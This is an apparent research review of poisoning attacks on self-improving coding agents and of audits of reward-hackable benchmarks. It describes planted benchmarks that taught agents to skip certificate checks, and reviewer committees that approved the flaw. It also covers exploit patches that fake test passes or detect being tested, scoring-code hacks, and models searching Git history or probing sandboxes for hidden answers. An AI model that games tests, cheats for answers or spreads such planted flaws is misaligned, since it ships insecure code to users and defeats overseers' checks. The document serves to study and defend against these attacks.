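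The poisoned benchmark has five Python tasks, each asking for a function that fetches something over HTTPS. Every test server presents an untrusted certificate, so only code that skips the certificate check passes. The tests don't mention this flaw or check the code for it. A clean version is identical except that its servers present trusted certificates.

Like the pylint test that accepts only a helper named `get_annotation`, these tests require something the prompt leaves out. But that function name is arbitrary, while skipping the certificate check is a sensible way to handle the test server, so a reviewer might see an ordinary test setup. A mining pipeline would presumably accept the task too. The harm comes later, if the agent also skips the check on servers with valid certificates.

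Roesner and Kohno originally hoped to poison the benchmarks without rewarding the flaw, which would have made the poison harder to detect. In early trials, however, the benchmarks worked best when the agent had to write the flaw to pass. The attacker could write the entire benchmark, including its scoring, but could not change the agent, harness or model. An author who publishes tasks on a hub has similar control, while a contributor to a repository would control far less.

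### Results on neutral tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) grows a tree of agent versions and usually adds tools to them. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always builds on its best version so far and edits its coder's instructions. In Hyperagents, a more general successor to the DGM, one agent edits another's instructions.

The published version of the DGM resisted the attack. Its prompt tells the model to favor general coding skills over fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the model never proposed a tool that would write insecure code. Roesner and Kohno removed that guidance and encouraged tools that generate reusable code. They acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't make these changes, so their DGM results apply only to the altered system. They did not change the prompts of SICA or Hyperagents, but they fixed a leak of answers through Git history in Hyperagents and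 the DGM.

After each evolution, the researchers gave an agent ten neutral tasks, three times each. The tasks involved fetching from public addresses with valid certificates and contained no hint of the flaw.

| System | Model | Insecure solutions after poisoned benchmark | Insecure solutions after clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
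| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not tested |

The clean runs make it unlikely that the models write insecure code by default. The 30 solutions in each run come from a single evolved agent, so they measure how consistently that agent makes the mistake. The share of poisoned evolutions that produced a contaminated agent, 7 of 11, is a better measure of how often the attack works. Even this is not a general success rate, because Roesner and Kohno chose the benchmark after early trials showed it was promising.

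In SICA and Hyperagents, the insecure instruction appeared within one to three generations. In all seven successful evolutions, Roesner and Kohno tested the final agent, the one a user would have run.

Several instructions were more cautious than the code they led to. In SICA, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the coder should provide a way to skip certificate verification when needed, because self-issued certificates are common in testing. It then skipped verification on every neutral task, although none needed it.

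### Why some attempts failed

In the altered DGM, gpt-oss-120b built tools that could write the insecure code, and in one run a tool did so by default. But on the neutral tasks the model never called these tools and wrote its own code, which checked certificates. Sonnet 4.5 responded to the certificate errors more carefully. It built one tool that searched for trusted certificates and another that skipped the check only on request.

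Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless wrote insecure code in all three of its runs on SICA and Hyperagents. One likely reason is that a tool does nothing until the model calls it, whereas a standing instruction reaches the model with the task. The wording of the self-improvement prompts may also matter. Roesner and Kohno note that they varied models and systems together, so they can't separate these causes.

Other models avoided contamination only because they couldn't run the systems. On Hyperagents, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced only empty or broken edits, and gpt-oss-120b was also too weak to run SICA. A more capable model would therefore remove one obstacle to the attack, even if it were also more careful about security. The most capable model that completed the experiments was Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model as of late 2025. Roesner and Kohno used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to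 write the benchmarks but didn't test it inside an agent.

The original DGM prompt seems to have protected the system by accident. Its designers wanted to prevent agents from specializing in the benchmark, and the attack needs that specialization. *HarnessCompass* (2026) similarly limits self-edits to changes that don't depend on particular tasks. The rule is meant to improve performance on new tasks, but it might also make this attack harder.

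The results depended as much on the choice of flaw as on the system. Before running full evolutions, Roesner and Kohno ran cheaper trials on the altered DGM to test whether five flaws would survive each step of self-improvement. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Flaw | Insecure attempts on poisoned tasks | Insecure attempts on clean tasks | Proposals that included the flaw | Finished tools that contained it |
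|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped certificate check | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 22 of 24 |
| Backdoor that returns every record | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 40 | 6 of 24 |
| Running input text as code | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 40 | Not tested |
| Unchecked redirects to other servers | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 40 | Not tested |
| Missing permission check | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 40 | Not tested |

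The model often wrote a flaw into its solutions and then left it out when describing a general improvement. When the flaw was running input text as code, gpt-oss-120b proposed a safe tool for the same job. The attack using unchecked redirects failed instead because Qwen3.5-397B already wrote them on most clean tasks, so an attacker would have had little to add.

The backdoor got further but rarely spread to neutral tasks. When the tests allowed but did not require it, no evolved agent reproduced it on neutral tasks. When the tests required it, one of two Qwen3.5-397B runs on the altered DGM produced it in 12 of 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents correctly identified the missing feature as the cause of their failures but wrote no general instruction to add it. Roesner and Kohno think the models treated the backdoor as a convention specific to the poisoned tasks, whereas skipping a certificate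 check is a familiar programming practice. If so, an outsider could more easily spread an existing bad coding practice than introduce a new one.

Two more flaws that shared the certificate flaw's properties also worked, though less reliably. One benchmark supplied the wrong keys for checking signed login tokens, so only code that ignored the signatures could pass. On neutral tasks, the evolved agents ignored signatures in 43 of 48 solutions on the altered DGM, 35 of 48 on Hyperagents and 15 of 48 on SICA, while the original agents never did. The other benchmark encouraged an unsafe way of loading configuration files. The altered DGM used it in all 30 solutions. SICA in 9 solutions and Hyperagents in 23 used a less dangerous option that was still riskier than the safe one.

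### Spread to unrelated work

Roesner and Kohno tested whether the contaminated agents would also skip the certificate check on tasks unlike the benchmark. They used five tasks in which fetching something was a small part of the job, such as installing a package, finding a city's coordinates or downloading a user's picture. The seven contaminated agents skipped the check in 101 of 105 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS in words, and in 92 of 105 when only the web address showed it. The original agents never skipped it. The contaminated agents still completed the tasks, so a developer who tested only whether the code worked would not have noticed the problem.

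Adding a security hint to a task's name didn't reliably make contaminated agents behave safely. All the agents contaminated by the login-token benchmark behaved safely on tasks with such names, but a contaminated Hyperagents agent still skipped the certificate check on a function whose name indicated a secure fetch.

### Reviewers who shared the goal

SICA has a committee of three model reviewers, each with a different prompt, that examines every proposed change, and it approved the insecure instructions. In the Qwen3.5-397B runs, all three reviewers endorsed skipping the check in every case, and their objections concerned complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent that edits the instructions recognized the problem and proposed returning to a conditional rule. The committee asked for simpler guidance, and the insecure instruction stayed in place.

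The committee failed partly because nobody had asked it to consider security. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto insecure proposals. In the first generation, this reviewer noticed the weakened check but approved it, reasoning that the weakened check applied only to testing and that strict checking would make the agent fail. Half of the neutral solutions were insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer insisted on trying a verified connection first, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single trial with one model, but it suggests that a reviewer that knows the benchmark score may treat it as a reason to accept a flaw.

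### Further evolution on other benchmarks

To find out whether contamination would fade, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and continued its evolution under four conditions. They added a task on certificates to CWEval, a general security benchmark that tests whether code is both correct and secure. They also wrote a corrective benchmark that resembled the poisoned one but penalized skipping the check.

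| Continued evolution on | Altered DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned benchmark | 29 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean benchmark | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CWEval with added task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Corrective benchmark | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because code that skips the check also passes when certificates are valid, so nothing rewarded the agent for removing the instruction.

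The failure of CWEval is more surprising. The added task didn't mention HTTPS or include a web address, so the agents often solved it without using the contaminated instruction or tool. They could pass it about half the time and still write insecure code whenever a task mentioned HTTPS. The Hyperagents agent scored only 12.5% on CWEval after continued evolution, so it may have learned little from the benchmark. The SICA result is clearer because its agent scored 100% and still wrote insecure code on every neutral task.

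The corrective benchmark worked much better, but only someone who already knew about the poison could have written it. Even with this benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the insecure instruction. SICA kept a version of it limited to self-issued certificates, although a developer who measured only SICA's output would have concluded that the problem was gone. The altered DGM added a safe tool but sometimes still used the insecure one.

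### Mixing poisoned tasks with clean ones

Every task in the certificate benchmark was poisoned, but an outsider could rarely poison every task in a mined set. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether the attack would still work if someone mixed the poisoned tasks into a larger benchmark such as SWE-bench.

Some agents write "skills", reusable instructions they can load for later tasks. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an attacker add 20 poisoned tasks to the 40 or 50 clean tasks from which an agent learned. The attacker wanted the agent to produce extra output whenever a trigger appeared. Across 12 combinations of skill-writing system and dataset, with Kimi-K2.5 as the model, the attack had an average success rate of 79.6% and lowered accuracy on clean tasks by an average of about one percentage point. A simpler attack with a fixed recipe had an average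 success rate of 37.6%.

The simpler attacks failed at different points. Sometimes the agent never wrote the attacker's rule into a skill. Sometimes it wrote the rule but didn't load the skill, much as gpt-oss-120b never called its own insecure tools. Sometimes it loaded the skill but ignored the rule. The stronger attack identified which step had failed and revised the poisoned tasks to address it.

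That attacker had advantages that a contributor to public code would lack. Each poisoned task stated the unwanted behavior openly, so a reader could have found it. The attacker also had access to the clean tasks and tuned the poison by repeatedly running a copy of the learning process. The tasks involved spreadsheets and questions about tables and documents rather than repositories, and about 30% of them were poisoned.

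Repetition seems to matter in these systems. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who contributes records of past attempts instead of tasks. Three consistent records in a batch of 30 were enough to plant a behavior in a skill, while a single record was much less effective. An agent that looks for recurring patterns is more likely to adopt a requirement it meets several times.

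### Relevance to training a model's parameters

These agents wrote a general rule from a few failures, and the rule then applied to every similar task. GRPO has no step in which the model writes such a rule. GRPO might teach a model to skip the certificate check only when a server's certificate is untrusted, or it might teach a broader habit. Nobody has published a test of the certificate benchmark with reinforcement learning.

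The early trials suggest that the benchmark would give GRPO something to reinforce. Both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B skipped the check in 4 of 10 attempts at the poisoned tasks, so groups of rollouts would probably have mixed results. Ordinary tasks that involve HTTPS would do little to correct the habit, since insecure code passes their tests too. Clean training also failed to remove the backdoors in Boisvert et al. and Hu et al.

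The amount of poison is harder to compare. In a benchmark of five tasks, one edit can raise the score from near the bottom to 100%, so selection strongly favors it. In a training set of 50,000 tasks, the same five tasks would account for a tiny share of the updates. Judging by Guo and colleagues' results, the small share might not matter in itself, but their attack used 200 poisoned items rather than five.

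Recovery is easier when only the harness has changed. A person can read the insecure rule and delete it, and ordinary code-scanning tools would probably catch the certificate flaw. The developer can also return to the original agent, because the underlying model is unaffected. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets as one of its attacks, and a model that has learned from such a dataset cannot be repaired by deleting a line of text.

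*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites HELIX, a system that evolves the model and harness together. In such a system, a contaminated instruction could shape the rollouts on which the model trains, and deleting the instruction afterwards might not remove the behavior the model learned from it.

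## Audits of how often public tasks reward wrong solutions

An honest contributor can write a test that accepts a broken fix, and a task built from that test goes through the same checks as one that an outsider has tampered with. Several teams have searched public tasks for such accidental flaws, and their results show how much the existing checks miss. The results don't show that anyone planted a flaw, because what a test accepts seldom reveals why its author wrote it that way.

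Accidental flaws are an imperfect guide to planted ones. An outsider would try to make a planted test look reasonable, so it might pass checks that catch careless work. But a planted test is harder to write, because it must reward one chosen behavior rather than whatever mistakes slip past it. Frequent accidental flaws would also make a planted test easier to hide, since a reviewer who sees odd tests every day has little reason to suspect the next one.

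A loose test accepts wrong solutions, so using it in training tolerates bad behavior. Tests can also be so narrow that they reject correct solutions, as the pylint test does when a patch names its helper something other than `get_annotation`. Training on a narrow test requires arbitrary behavior.

### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured loose tests by trying to exploit them. The paper's November 2026 revision replaces the figures published in June. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had four steps.

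1. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, its fail-to-pass tests and the start of the gold patch (30 lines), with a warning not to copy that fix. It wrote as many as three patches that were meant to pass without actually fixing the bug.
2. SWE-bench's own software ran the tests on the patches that the model had rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence.
3. Rajan compared the text of each passing patch with the gold patch and discarded copies.
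4. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script on both versions. A patch counted as an exploit if any result differed, and a task counted as hackable if it accepted at least one exploit.

Of the 127 patches tested, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the gold fix under a different label. The June version counted all 14 as hackable, or 28.6% of the 49 tasks. The corrected count is 11, or 22.4%. One exploit for Django returned the exact value the test expected regardless of the input, and one for astropy, an astronomy library, checked whether a test was calling it and behaved differently if so.

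With the same instructions, a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, hacked 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs, and 35 of the 49 in at least one run. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, so the earlier 22.4% is not a fixed property of SWE-bench Verified.

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, because a bug can have several valid fixes. So Rajan also counted only the cases where the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes, which gives 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches, but Rajan read the Sonnet 4 patches and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had accepted a real hack.

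The attacker was also given an excerpt from the gold patch, which an agent in training would lack. When Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, partly because 31% of its passing patches then turned out to be the gold fix. For a small bug, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to fix it. The sample also covered only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, astropy and Django.

Rajan examined whether weak tests inflate the scores that developers publish. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means, so most of the gap arises because hackable tasks are easier to pass. After pooling the three runs, Rajan still found a modest extra advantage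 on hackable tasks (p = 0.014).

### Wrong fixes in released training data

Those attacks show what a test would accept from a model trying to cheat. Rajan also examined data that developers had already trained on, to see what tests had accepted from models doing ordinary work.

SWE-smith trained a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to imitate 5,016 attempts selected because their patches passed the tasks' tests, and released those attempts. Rajan set aside patches identical to the gold fix, checked one remaining patch per task in 12 repositories, and got a clear result for 873. The share that looked wrong shrank as the standard for calling a patch wrong became stricter.

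| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the gold fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by a model reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 18 of the 169 differences unclear and 91 harmless, for example because only the order of the output had changed. A second model, which couldn't see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first had judged wrong and marked 32 others as wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labeled these cases, and models from one company wrote the scripts and did all the reviewing, so the models may miss the same errors.

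One of the rewarded patches weakened the security of a token endpoint for OAuth, a common standard that lets one application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The endpoint is where the application requests the credential it needs to do this. The model's patch dropped the check that the request had arrived over HTTPS and the check on the method used to sign it. Without the HTTPS check, the server could send credentials over a connection that others can read. The tests still passed, and the attempt went into the training data as an example of good work.

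The result resembles the certificate benchmark's, but the cause was different. Roesner and Kohno built their tests so that only insecure code could pass. The OAuth tests presumably would have passed a secure patch too, but they didn't detect the missing checks in the insecure one, so the model that learned from the attempt was trained on it as a correct solution.

Rajan ran the same check on 3,231 attempts used to train another model, R2EGym-32B, in five repositories. Of the 485 patches with a clear result, reviewers judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong fixes. At least one of these also had security consequences, because it sent login cookies to every subdomain even when a website had turned on the setting that restricts them to a single address.

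A later pass over the remaining SWE-smith attempts raised the number of confirmed wrong fixes to 324, about 6.5% of all 5,016 attempts. Rajan found a lower rate in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of attempts on tasks from a second version of SWE-rebench, where 9 of 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%) were wrong. The 2.3% is a lower bound, because Rajan didn't review attempts that differed from the gold fix only on inputs outside the issue.

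Two of the nine are especially relevant to mined tasks. Their pull requests combined the fix for the issue with unrelated work, and the tests checked only the unrelated work. A patch that did nothing to fix the issue earned the full reward. The pipelines' acceptance condition doesn't catch these tasks, because it doesn't depend on the issue description.

A contributor who fixes two things at once can create this flaw by accident. An outsider could also create it on purpose, although a judging model that compares the statement with the tests, like the ones the SWE-Universe and Qwen teams use, might catch such a complete mismatch.

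### Terminal tasks and shared scoring code

Terminal tasks ask an agent to get something done on a command line, such as installing software or repairing a server. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for shortcuts in 1,968 of these tasks from five benchmarks. The models saw only the task descriptions. Another model then judged whether each passing attempt was a hack or an honest solution.

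The judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16%. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some attempts replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. Others installed empty packages under the names of the required software.

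This audit is closer to training conditions than Rajan's main experiment, because an agent in training also sees only the task and its workspace. The models were told to cheat, however, so the audit doesn't measure how often they would do so unprompted. The 16% found with these three models is a minimum, since a task that none of them hacked may still contain a flaw.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher numbers. Its system, BenchJack, has a coding agent read a benchmark's scoring code, list the weaknesses and write a program that earns the highest score without doing the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and scored nearly 100% on nine of them without solving any task.

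Zhong and colleagues' models hacked 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 15%. BenchJack hacked more than 90% of what appears to be the same set. The results differ because Zhong and colleagues' models attacked one task at a time without seeing the scoring code, while BenchJack could read that code and look for a weakness that all the tasks share. It often found one in the surrounding software rather than in the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent's code and the tests run in the same container, and a patch could add a nine-line configuration file that changed every reported result to a pass.

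SWE-bench restores the original test files before scoring, but it doesn't remove new files that the agent has created. The pipeline in *Li²SAO* also restores protected test files. Whether it would stop an attack that relies on new files depends on what else it removes or protects, so even safeguards that seem sensible need testing against actual attacks.

BenchJack's scores are more informative than its total of 219 flaws. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or an entire benchmark, and some do no harm on their own. For instance, unneeded internet access matters only if something useful is online. BenchJack audited benchmarks rather than training sets. Training sets often use the same software, but a developer may have hardened its own copy.

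A mistake in shared scoring code affects every task that uses it. Similarly, on an environment hub, someone whose package supplies scoring code to other environments can influence all of them, while a flawed test in a pull request usually affects only one or a few tasks.

Newer benchmarks are harder to exploit, though not uniformly. Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt per task with only the agent's view and another with the tests visible. The model hacked 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both only after reading the verifier, and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks. In SWE-bench Pro V2 it hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks, even though the maintainers had already repaired or retired 480 of the original 731. One accepted patch added an option meant to reject untrusted command arguments, but it rejected only the two that the tests tried.

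Models trying to score well submit wrong patches that pass the tests much less often. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard, and reviewers confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, which is also a lower bound. Still, the gap between 0.9% and the attack rates suggests that loose tests are common and that capable models mostly don't need to exploit them on tasks they can solve.

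### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits looked mainly at the opposite error, in which tasks reject correct solutions. After examining SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the flawed tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading, and attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in real software projects.

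In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user who independently audited the full benchmark reports a similar result. The user says 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because the issue is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. Some tests require the exact class names the original developer chose. According to the user, such tasks measure whether a model can read the maintainers' minds or has memorized what they wrote.

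OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan also describes the flaw this way, and OpenAI's own examples support that description. Wang, Li and colleagues instead write that OpenAI found many tasks whose flawed tests could accept incorrect solutions.

| Audit | What the auditors examined | Result | Error measured |
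|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attacks | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 22.4% hackable by Sonnet 4, 57.8% by Sonnet 5.5 | Tests that could accept wrong work |
| Rajan, SWE-smith data | 873 patches that had passed | 6.9% wrong | Wrong work that tests did accept |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym data | 485 patches that had passed | 5.4% wrong | Wrong work that tests did accept |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 terminal tasks | 16% hackable | Verifiers that could accept wrong work |
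| Wang, Li and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | Near-perfect scores on 9 | Scoring systems that could accept no work at all |
| OpenAI, Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% broken | Mostly tasks that reject correct work |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 hard tasks | At least 59.4% flawed | Tests that reject correct work |

The narrow tests may matter more to an outsider than the loose ones, because they reward only the behavior they require. The audits suggest that arbitrary requirements are common even in benchmarks that people have checked. None of the auditors measured how often such requirements would be harmful if a model generalized them, though a required class name almost never would be.

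### Answers left in the version history

A model can also pass a test by finding the answer, and the most troublesome source of answers has been later commits that a careless build leaves in Git's storage. A branch is only a name that points to a commit, so resetting a repository moves the name back without deleting the later commits. Git's clean-up removes only commits that nothing points to, and by default it waits for a grace period first. Git also keeps a log of where names used to point, which protects the old commits for longer. A copied repository may also include the original project's other branches, some of which can be ahead of the base commit.

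In 2025, Jacob Kahn reported the loophole on SWE-bench's issue tracker, and a blog post described Claude 4 reading future commits. Gui lists later reports of the same behavior on SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang, Li and colleagues note that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found some models doing this.

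The largest published effect comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to the summary in Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix from the Git history or the public web in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by a similar amount. Claude's score would have fallen much further if it had failed every task where it had retrieved the fix, so it could evidently solve many of those tasks without copying.

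Gui's experiment, in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for an answer that wasn't there. Besides the baseline, it covered eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Gui sorted their attempts by how far they strayed from what an engineer might legitimately do:

- Low severity: looking through other branches for later commits, or trying to download the fix from the original project
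- High severity: searching Git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to
- Critical severity: searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox

Eighteen of the 20 tasks drew at least one such attempt. The other two were among the tasks where the models' results varied least, which Gui treats as a sign that a task is easy. Models usually tried to solve the task legitimately first and started searching when they got stuck. In one run, DeepSeek's model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole repository and that the fix might still be in storage. It searched the Git records, tried the network and scanned the disk without success, then worked on the bug. A GLM model recalled that FFmpeg's later code contained the fix, tried and failed to download it, then worked out the answer from the source.

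The tables in Gui's paper record whether a behavior appeared in any of three runs, so they don't show how often each model did it. Some of the searches were reasonable. One task involved a broken build system, and Gui accepts that looking at installed packages was part of the job. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only on that task, so Gui treats it as clean.

Cursor's figure of 63% for Opus 4.8 Max is hard to reconcile with that verdict, but the two tests differed. Only Cursor's environment contained answers, the harnesses were different, and Gui counts a routine look through the full history as honest even if it reveals later commits. If a model found the fix that way and used it, Cursor would count that as retrieving the fix, while Gui might not count it as cheating. Until someone runs both tests under the same rules, it's safer to conclude that Opus 4.8 didn't search for answers on Gui's 20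 tasks than that Claude models have stopped doing so.

Other experiments support the link between task difficulty and cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that software could detect with certainty when a model used one. In three of the games, five models used the flaws more often as the game became harder. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it.

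If a task's answer has leaked, reinforcement learning would reward an agent for searching for it, as it would reward any other shortcut that makes passing easier. An agent that copies the gold patch also copies everything the contributor put in it, including code not requested in the issue.

### Does training on flawed tests change the model?

The audits by Rajan, Zhong and colleagues, and Wang, Li and colleagues don't answer this question because none of them involved training a model. The June version of Rajan's paper suggested training on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same amount of computing. Zhang (2026) preregistered and ran an experiment of this kind in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, publishing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

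Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public collection. Five training runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per problem, and five based it on about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. All runs used the same model, problems and settings and lasted 400 steps. Zhang then tested all the models on 292 problems they hadn't trained on, using the larger sets of tests.

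The models trained on the stricter tests did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74, so the difference can't be distinguished from zero. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any difference below 1.5 points as acceptably small, and the result was well within that limit. The limit was generous, though, because training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, and a loss of 1.5 points would have erased at least half the gain.

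Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems in the stricter tests or the way they ran, so both sets of tests were imperfect.

The flaws also persisted, because a loose test accepts the same wrong program every time and the error doesn't average out as random noise would. Before training, Zhang took 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This check predicted well which problems would reward wrong code during training. On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

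Zhang attributes the small effect to how GRPO compares rollouts. When right and wrong programs both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt failed the stricter tests, so only wrong code was reinforced. Even so, wrong code's share of the rewards stayed flat throughout training. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and Zhang concludes that the loose tests selected existing errors rather than introducing new ones.

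Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed similar patterns during training. Runs of 800 steps did too, although there were too few with Meta's model to rule out slow growth. The first model showed a more worrying sign, a 1.6-point disadvantage on unseen problems of the kind with loose tests, but this reversed in the second.

This is reassuring about accidental flaws in short tasks at the scale Zhang tested, but much less so about planted ones. On the problem that leaked the most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single behavior to reinforce. A planted test would reward the same behavior each time. Zhang also cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who inserted errors into the reward for arithmetic problems. Systematic errors did far more damage than random ones, and the damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their rate.

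Zhang's measure would probably miss a planted behavior anyway, because it compared how many problems the models solved, and the models that Guo and colleagues poisoned solved about as many programming problems as their clean counterparts. To test whether flawed tasks can shape a coding agent, researchers would have to look for the specific behavior that the flaws reward, in a model that works on whole repositories.

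A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave badly elsewhere, but the evidence is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking learned in production coding environments led to wider misalignment. Zhang argues that this depended on the model treating what it did as cheating, whereas loose tests mostly reward code that reads like an honest attempt. In a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues, correcting the reward cut the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model could still hack.

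## Known incidents and expert estimates of likelihood

There appears to be no public report of anyone planting a training environment, or a pull request meant for a mining pipeline, to shape a model. The auditors who found many flawed tasks didn't trace any of them to an attacker, but they weren't trying to.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned coding agents this way, because few people could notice if someone had. The published pipelines don't check who wrote a task's tests, the largest companies don't disclose which tasks they train on, and no developer is known to publish regular checks for planted tasks. Someone who found a planted requirement could also mistake it for an honest contributor's carelessness.

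Suppose, for illustration, there was a 10% chance that somebody had already planted a poisoned task. If a planted task had an 80% chance of becoming public knowledge, the lack of public reports would lower that estimate to about 2%. If it had a 5% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%. The real situation is probably closer to the second case.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

The closest claimed case concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A pseudonymous researcher, Pliny the Liberator, had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) for more than 25 models on GitHub. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a short request mentioning Pliny made R1 drop its restrictions, even without internet access, and concluded that DeepSeek must have trained the model on the collection.

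They inferred this from R1's behavior and gave no evidence about its training data. They also didn't compare R1 with a similar model trained without the collection. R1 could have learned about Pliny from other web pages, and a model with weak safety training might have complied anyway. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) nevertheless state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1". Even if Banerjee and Aarne are right, the collection was text for the model to read, and no test rewarded the model for acting on it.

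The case does illustrate how slowly poisoning might come to light. Figueroa credits Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI, with predicting in July 2024 that poisoned data would take about six months to affect released models, because AI companies retrain them only at intervals. If that is roughly right, nobody outside those companies could yet have seen the effects of a task planted in the past few months.

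### What attackers have placed on public platforms

The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign it calls FakeGit and tied them to about 6,600 accounts. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), more than 800 of the repositories posed as skills for AI agents or as servers that give agents extra tools. Public registries of AI tools carried more than 600 listings for FakeGit repositories, and some registries copied the attackers' README files onto their own pages.

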